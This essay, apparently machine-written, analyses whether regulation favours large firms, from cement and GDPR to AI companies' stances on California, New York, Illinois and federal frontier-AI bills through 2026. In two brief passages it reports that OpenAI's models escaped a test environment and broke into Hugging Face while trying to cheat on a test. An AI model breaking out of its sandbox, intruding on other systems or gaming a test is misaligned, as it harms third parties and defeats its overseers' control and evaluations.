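The cement makers' trade association fought the law's emission limits in court, although its certification of new plants protected the association's members.

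### Large plants that pay more

Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, found that American manufacturers' spending on running their pollution controls, per unit of economic activity, rose with the size of the plant and of the firm that owned it. If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, larger plants should have spent less per unit. The paper used confidential Census Bureau surveys from 1974 to 2005, a much longer period than Pashigian's, and took account of each plant's industry, state and year.

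This is strong evidence against the idea that environmental rules generally cost small manufacturers more, but it contradicts Pashigian less directly than it seems to. A small plant that closes because it cannot afford to comply drops out of the surveys, which then record only plants with manageable costs. The spending figures also leave out the initial cost of equipment and certification, which kept new firms out of the cement industry. And a small plant may spend little because it is exempt or breaking the rules.

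Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, studied all kinds of regulation across the whole economy. They used descriptions of the work in each occupation to estimate that employers spent an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bill on complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with the size of the workplace up to about 500 employees and then fell, so medium-sized employers had the heaviest burden. Exemptions could explain why the share is low for small workplaces, and savings from spreading fixed costs could explain why it falls for large ones.

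Older estimates for the whole economy are quite different. *Employment and output effects of federal regulations on small business* (2021) cites Crain and Crain's estimate that regulation costs $11,724 per employee at firms with fewer than 50 employees and $9,083 at those with more than 100. Crain and Crain prepared their estimate for the National Association of Manufacturers, which campaigns against regulation. Trebbi and colleagues had more detailed data but counted only labour, so they would miss a small firm's spending on machinery or outside tests.

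### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers whose software they used for advertising, measuring traffic and similar tasks. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

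A larger share of a smaller market is not necessarily a gain. If a large supplier has 50 customers and its small competitors have 50 between them, and the large one loses 10 percent while the small ones lose 20 percent, its share rises from 50 to 53 percent, but it has five fewer customers. Fixed costs may not be the main reason for the shift to large suppliers, because a website can be held responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data and so has a reason to choose large suppliers that it trusts to obey the law.

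Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on newcomers to Google's app store. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the loss of new apps was probably more serious.

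### What decides who gains

The studies disagree partly because they examined rules with different features.

| Feature of the rule | Whom it tends to favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same cost whatever the output | Firms with high output | Toy tests |
| A cost on every unit sold | Neither large nor small firms | User fees on cigarettes |
| Exemption below a certain size | Firms under the limit | Small batches of toys |
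| Stricter terms for new plants | Existing plants of any size | Cement |
| More inspections of large plants | Small plants | Possibly American pollution rules |

At a Resources for the Future workshop in 2011, Shadbegian pointed out that regulators may choose whom to inspect partly by size. Suppose that compliance costs $100,000 a year and the fine for ignoring the rule is $200,000. A large plant that expects an inspection every year will comply. A small plant with a 10 percent chance of inspection faces an expected fine of $20,000, so if it cares only about money, it will break the rule. The same rule then costs the large plant five times as much, on average, as the small one.

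Exemptions can remove most of a small firm's disadvantage, but they penalise growth. A toy maker that saves $1,000 a year on each of 40 products through an exemption would have to pay another $40,000 a year once it grew past the limit. At a 10% profit margin, it would need $400,000 in extra annual sales to cover that cost, so some firms will prefer to stay small. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by phasing in requirements. Several AI bills have lighter rules for smaller developers.

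An exemption may also leave the public less safe, because a child can swallow a loose part from a handmade toy as easily as from a factory-made one. Pashigian expected environmental groups and the owners of large plants to oppose special treatment for small plants, which would be another coalition of Baptists and bootleggers.

### Market share and safety

Peltzman's point that a rule may do good and still favour big firms applies to the cotton dust standard. Viscusi (1985), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that the standard had improved workers' health as expected, at a much lower cost than the government had predicted. He still thought the cost far exceeded the value of the benefit and that more efficient methods were available. These findings hold whether or not large mills gained from the standard.

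Ryan likewise left the benefits of cleaner air out of his calculation for cement, so it cannot show whether the 1990 law was worthwhile. But the timing favoured established producers. Certification raised the cost of a new plant at once, while the Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue final limits on the newly regulated pollutants. To Ryan's knowledge, by 2009 no cement maker had changed its production process because of the law. The air may still have been somewhat cleaner in the meantime, because the higher cost of entry reduced cement production.

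## What frontier AI companies have backed and opposed, 2023 to 2026

California's law on the most capable AI models, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of which companies it helped. Their statements about it are easier to establish. Since 2023, the developers of these models have gone from calling for regulation in general to supporting or opposing particular bills. OpenAI has changed its position most, while Anthropic has backed regulation more steadily.

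The table covers public statements and signatures, not lobbying or campaign money. A company with a blank cell may still have taken a position or let a trade association take one for it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | Thought it probably worthwhile but did not endorse it | Opposed | Opposed | | Its owner, Elon Musk, was in favour |
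| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | | Opposed | | | | |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Sought another way to comply, then backed the law after it passed | Endorsed | | Called it a positive step | | |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Says it has supported it | Welcomed it when signed | | | | |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Supported in April | | | | | |
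| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Says it has supported it | | | | | |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress, 2026 | Praised many provisions of the draft | Wanted state laws left alone unless the federal law was rigorous | | | | |

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year, according to a count by the group Issue One reported in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). That figure covers every subject they lobbied on and does not show which side they took.

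xAI went to court instead. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, as did the Justice Department. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Altman's call for licensing

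In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted independent audits and lighter treatment for small companies. His licensing proposal would have been stricter than any of the American measures in the table, none of which requires a company to get government permission before it builds or releases a model.

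OpenAI was less welcoming to the European Union's AI Act, which was close to passing and puts heavy requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. In a 2022 paper sent to European officials and later obtained by TIME, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

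In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. In May 2025 Altman, who had earlier supported having the government approve models, told another Senate committee that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

### California's first bill

SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

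OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing over inadequate safety practices before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of them, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. Musk wrote that California should "probably" pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

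### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which did not require audits or the ability to shut a model down. Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. They must generally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

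OpenAI's position on SB 53 is disputed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), lists the bill among the state laws that OpenAI "has supported". But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against it in 2025.

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom on behalf of OpenAI. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) neither named the bill nor took a position on it. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and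 had already agreed to let a federal centre test its models, so under this rule it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, with a warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

The legislature gave OpenAI only part of this. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but only for incident reporting. OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, saying it created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

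OpenAI did not publicly support SB 53 as a bill but has supported it as a law. "Lobbied against" is a fair description of OpenAI's letter, which did not ask Newsom to veto the bill but proposed an approach that would have exempted frontier developers from most of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not specify what lobbying OpenAI did, and some of it may have gone further than the letter.

### The moratorium, the EU code and New York

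In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in the New York Times and called for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding rules on general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

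New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it. The bill's author, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman running for Congress.

### OpenAI and the Illinois liability limit

In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited when people could sue AI developers over "critical harms". Tech Newsday lists these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill applied to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. Its safe harbour, or protection from liability, would have covered a developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly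 and had published its safety and transparency reports.

The bill would protect developers from liability only for very large accidents. Suppose a developer is careless but not reckless, and its model contributes to an accident that seriously injures 150 people. The victims could not hold the developer liable if it had published the reports. If the same carelessness injured 50 people and did little property damage, the bill would not apply and the victims could sue as usual.

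OpenAI said Illinois's SB 3444 would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses in the state use AI. One of its representatives, Caitlin Niedermeyer, also told legislators that inconsistent state requirements were a problem. The bill would have stopped applying if Congress passed an overlapping law.

OpenAI's later statements leave out the liability limit. In July 2026, Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that state laws should have three things in common: published safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits. By then Illinois legislators had passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside verification of some of what developers disclose. In September OpenAI listed SB 315, but not SB 3444, among the state laws it had supported.

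### Anthropic's condition for preemption

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration also opposed HB 286, a Utah bill sponsored by a Republican that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the senate.

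On 10 June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company also wanted Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Anthropic's recently published policy framework would eventually give the government authority to block dangerous releases.

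### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

OpenAI moved in the same direction over the summer. In his July post, Lehane praised the three states' laws but warned against "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. That month OpenAI discovered that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, watch for incidents such as break-ins to other computer systems, and adopt stricter security during development. These would have been substantial additions, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose and report what they do.

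On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. His proposed rules would include common testing requirements, independent assessments and incident reporting, and would apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories. Until Congress acted, he wanted states to keep raising their standards.

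OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day:

- SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 protects children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

The legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsement could influence only whether Newsom signed them. He signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills and said it had changed its mind because of recent advances in AI.

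### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft they published in June. That draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the draft.

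The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and those in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| | Who is covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
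| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Have a licensed verifier assess its safeguards at least every six months |

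A company has to pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. A company that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI would count as large, although it would be well below California's revenue threshold. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

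The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

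In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and other safeguards are good enough. If a company's framework promised tests for help with biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, the company could pass the audit by running the promised tests, and the verifier could still find the framework inadequate. The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could meet the standard with more risk than a less useful one.

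After an assessment, events would follow a fixed timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department its response and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a version of the report, from which it can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information.

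A company that violated these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally. Disobeying such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Of the measures in the table, this comes closest to the power that Altman asked for in 2023, although it would let the government stop a model only after finding an imminent danger, not require a licence in advance.

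A week before the bill's introduction, OpenAI's Lehane called the sponsors' work "a productive step forward" and said many of the proposal's provisions deserved support, but he did not endorse it.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The July federal bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, decide what AI their own agencies buy and apply laws not specific to AI.

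On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of the month that she had not released the full text.

The July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act would affect Utah's failed bill, HB 286, differently. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July version would bar both requirements. Under the November version, the stricter federal deadline of 72 hours would presumably still replace the 15-day one, but Utah could set a deadline of 24 hours or require more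 in the safety plan. The bill's child-protection sections could survive under either version.

Some comparisons would be harder. A state might require more frequent audits but a narrower safety plan, and someone would have to decide whether its law as a whole was more protective.

### Rival political committees

Wealthy supporters on each side of this debate also funded super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest networks focused on AI were Leading the Future, which wants light national rules that override state laws, and Public First, which wants stricter rules.

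| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary | $8 million against Bores, who lost | $15 million for Bores |

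The spending and results come from a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First supplied its own total. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted.

Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, so its better record does not show that it had more influence. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million in South Carolina on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First's results were also mixed. It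 spent more on Bores than on any other candidate Bloomberg mentions, but Wiener won a House seat with its help.

The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Anthropic gave money to Public First as a company, whereas the Brockmans gave theirs to Leading the Future personally. Their donations therefore don't prove OpenAI's position, but they are in some tension with it. OpenAI says that it has supported the RAISE Act, while its president helped pay for a campaign against the man who wrote it. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) draws a similar contrast between OpenAI, which works with the states, and the super PAC, which is pushing to override them. In September Brockman backed out of giving Leading the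 Future another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Meta set up its own political committees in 2025 to influence state elections. Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, far more than both AI networks combined, but mainly to help Republicans in general, so his spending is weak evidence of what xAI wants from AI regulation.

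### The trade association's position

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, has opposed state AI laws more openly than most individual companies. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

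CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act in July. At a panel on 1 December, its president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption was not an objective "for its own sake" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised national approach. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also warned of the cost of inconsistent state laws to small businesses. Federal minimum standards would create the harmonised approach CCIA wants only if states chose not to exceed them.

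### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Wiener will join the House in January, as will Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. More than two dozen current House members have formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety.

Trahan is expanding the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would widen incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

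Congress has not passed the national law that OpenAI wanted before adjournment. Any bill that fails to pass by early January must be reintroduced in the new Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a Trump veto.

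## How far the historical patterns explain the AI companies' positions

Commercial interest explains the AI companies' positions on chip exports quite well. There is much less support for critics' most common accusation, that the companies want regulation to keep out small competitors. The American bills exempt small developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for more regulation than the much larger Google, Meta or Microsoft.

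### Andreessen's bootleggers

A few weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called people who sincerely fear AI "Baptists" and chief executives who would profit from regulation "bootleggers". He thought the executives would get a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He cited the 2010 banking law as a precedent, because the largest banks grew larger after it passed. He also counted many professional critics of AI as bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them.

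The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, objected that one of its examples of paid critics was a group of Stanford researchers who had described AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complained in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen psychoanalysed worried people instead of answering them. Andreessen did argue that AI has no goals because it is not alive. But software can do harm in pursuit of a task whether or not it is alive, and his argument is less reassuring since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

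Andreessen also has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. His firm, a16z, invests in start-ups and describes its political programme as a defence of them. By his own standard, he could be a "bootlegger" for deregulation, someone who supports a policy because he would profit from it.

Academics who study regulatory capture in AI have often worried that companies will weaken safety regulation rather than support it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or the wrong priorities. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know little about AI get their expertise from the companies they regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI also threatens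 other powerful groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, which may try to influence a central regulator too.

Since people can use "capture" to explain both strict rules and weak ones, it helps to say in advance what the historical patterns predict.

| Historical pattern | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a compliant product back limits on the alternative | Companies that sell closed models seek limits on open ones | They defend open models |
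| Large firms back fixed costs | The largest companies ask for the costliest rules | Smaller companies ask for more |
| Firms accept rules in return for limits on liability | Support ends when the limits do | Companies back rules without them |
| Firms seek a national law as state laws multiply | Support rises as states act, but falls if stricter state laws survive | Companies back a national law that is only a floor |
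| Firms seek certification when customers hesitate | Requests for testing follow lost sales | Companies ask while sales are healthy |
| Firms bound by a rule want foreign competitors bound | American developers seek rules that reach China | They seek only domestic rules |

### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. A company with a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, so it can monitor users and add safeguards later. If regulators treated closed models as the safer product, the companies that sell them would benefit, much as DuPont expected to benefit from selling replacements for CFCs.

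In July 2026 the companies at first divided along these lines. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen's firm and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing "premature restrictions on open models". None of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, so it profits when there are more models of either kind.

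Google and OpenAI then signed the letter, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories by early August. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Supporting open models may have done little harm to OpenAI's business, since the company has released one itself and Lehane thinks most of them compete on cost and control rather than on the most advanced capabilities.

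Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition but not stop criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The same test could still be harder for open models to pass. If a test reveals a danger, a closed model's developer can restrict access and monitor use, but an open model's developer loses that control after release. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies. The prediction therefore partly fits Anthropic but not Google, and it fit OpenAI for only a few days.

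### Who would pay for the rules?

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stricter security while developers train and test their models. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to spend more on staff, technology and internal reviews.

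OpenAI had described the same mechanism in August 2025, when it wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It was arguing for an exemption for small developers, and Lehane was still asking for one in September 2026. The remark shows that OpenAI understood how regulation could hurt start-ups, but not that it wanted this to happen.

California's law applies only to large companies, so Kimura's start-ups would pay only if the state extended it. The barrier is more likely to affect a company just large enough to lose its exemption. If the FRONTIER Act's audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would take about 17 percent of the revenue of a developer with $60 million in sales, but 0.1 percent for one with $10 billion.

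But the smaller developer would lose the exemption only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. Compliance would add 3 percent to that spending. By comparison, Ryan estimated that the 1990 pollution law raised the cost of entering the cement industry by 22 percent. The cost of developing advanced AI is a much greater obstacle to newcomers than an audit, unless compliance costs far more than in this example.

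The rule might instead burden OpenAI's large competitors, although according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain if Google, Meta and xAI had to adopt them too. Similarly, a firm in Grey's model invests in cleaner equipment and then lobbies to make its competitor do the same.

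That explanation is plausible, but it depends on how much competitors already spend on safeguards, which outsiders don't know. Safeguards use a lot of computing power. If the cost of that computing power grows with the amount of training a company does, much of the cost of safeguards is closer to a per-unit cost than a fixed one, and gives a large company no advantage.

Company size does not explain which AI companies lead in supporting safety regulation. A June 2026 draft of the federal law would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI alike, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Google and Meta have far higher sales than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they opposed California's first bill and reportedly lobbied for the moratorium on state laws.

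### Liability and insurance

In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit liability, and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, said the bill would be a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

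Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whether or not they were at fault. She thought SB 3444 set a very low standard for companies. The bill also offered victims less than the nuclear and vaccine laws, which created funds to pay them.

OpenAI continued to support regulation after its proposals stopped including a liability limit. It may ask for a limit again, but it has not made its support conditional on getting one, whereas the nuclear companies threatened not to go ahead with their reactors without one. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 contradicts the prediction more directly.

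Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed something closer to the nuclear bargain. It would apply to events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses:

1. The developer would be liable without proof of fault.
2. Nobody else, such as a business using the model, would share that liability.
3. A cap would limit the total, but at a level well above what the developer could pay by itself.
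4. The developer would have to buy insurance for that liability.

Insurance matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. It would go bankrupt in such an accident, so its own expected loss is

$20 billion ÷ 1,000 = $20 million a year

With full insurance, the premium would have to cover

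$200 billion ÷ 1,000 = $200 million a year

If the insurer charged safer developers less, developers would have ten times as much reason to reduce the risk. Trout also worries that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay for the risk in advance. He expects insurers to pool their money, inspect developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have strong reasons to do.

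Trout concedes that liability would create new barriers to entry, but he cites scholars who expect AI to become a natural monopoly anyway. Setting the premium is a bigger problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers price the risk they bear fairly well, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. AI insurers would start without a comparable accident record, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over what counts as an AI incident.

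### National law and the states

OpenAI asked for a national standard based on voluntary cooperation in 2025 and for one with mandatory rules in 2026, after three states had adopted frontier safety laws. The carmakers changed their position in much the same way in the 1960s.

Unlike the carmakers, OpenAI also encouraged states to keep acting. Lehane hoped they would adopt similar safeguards for Congress to copy, which he called "reverse federalism". He also wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But OpenAI has been selective about which state rules it supports. In July it endorsed a milder Massachusetts bill than the one Anthropic had endorsed, according to Axios. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not comment on a Florida proposal that would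 let the state suspend an AI company's operations.

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June federal draft, which included a three-year preemption. Safety rules may not have been their only reason. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content.

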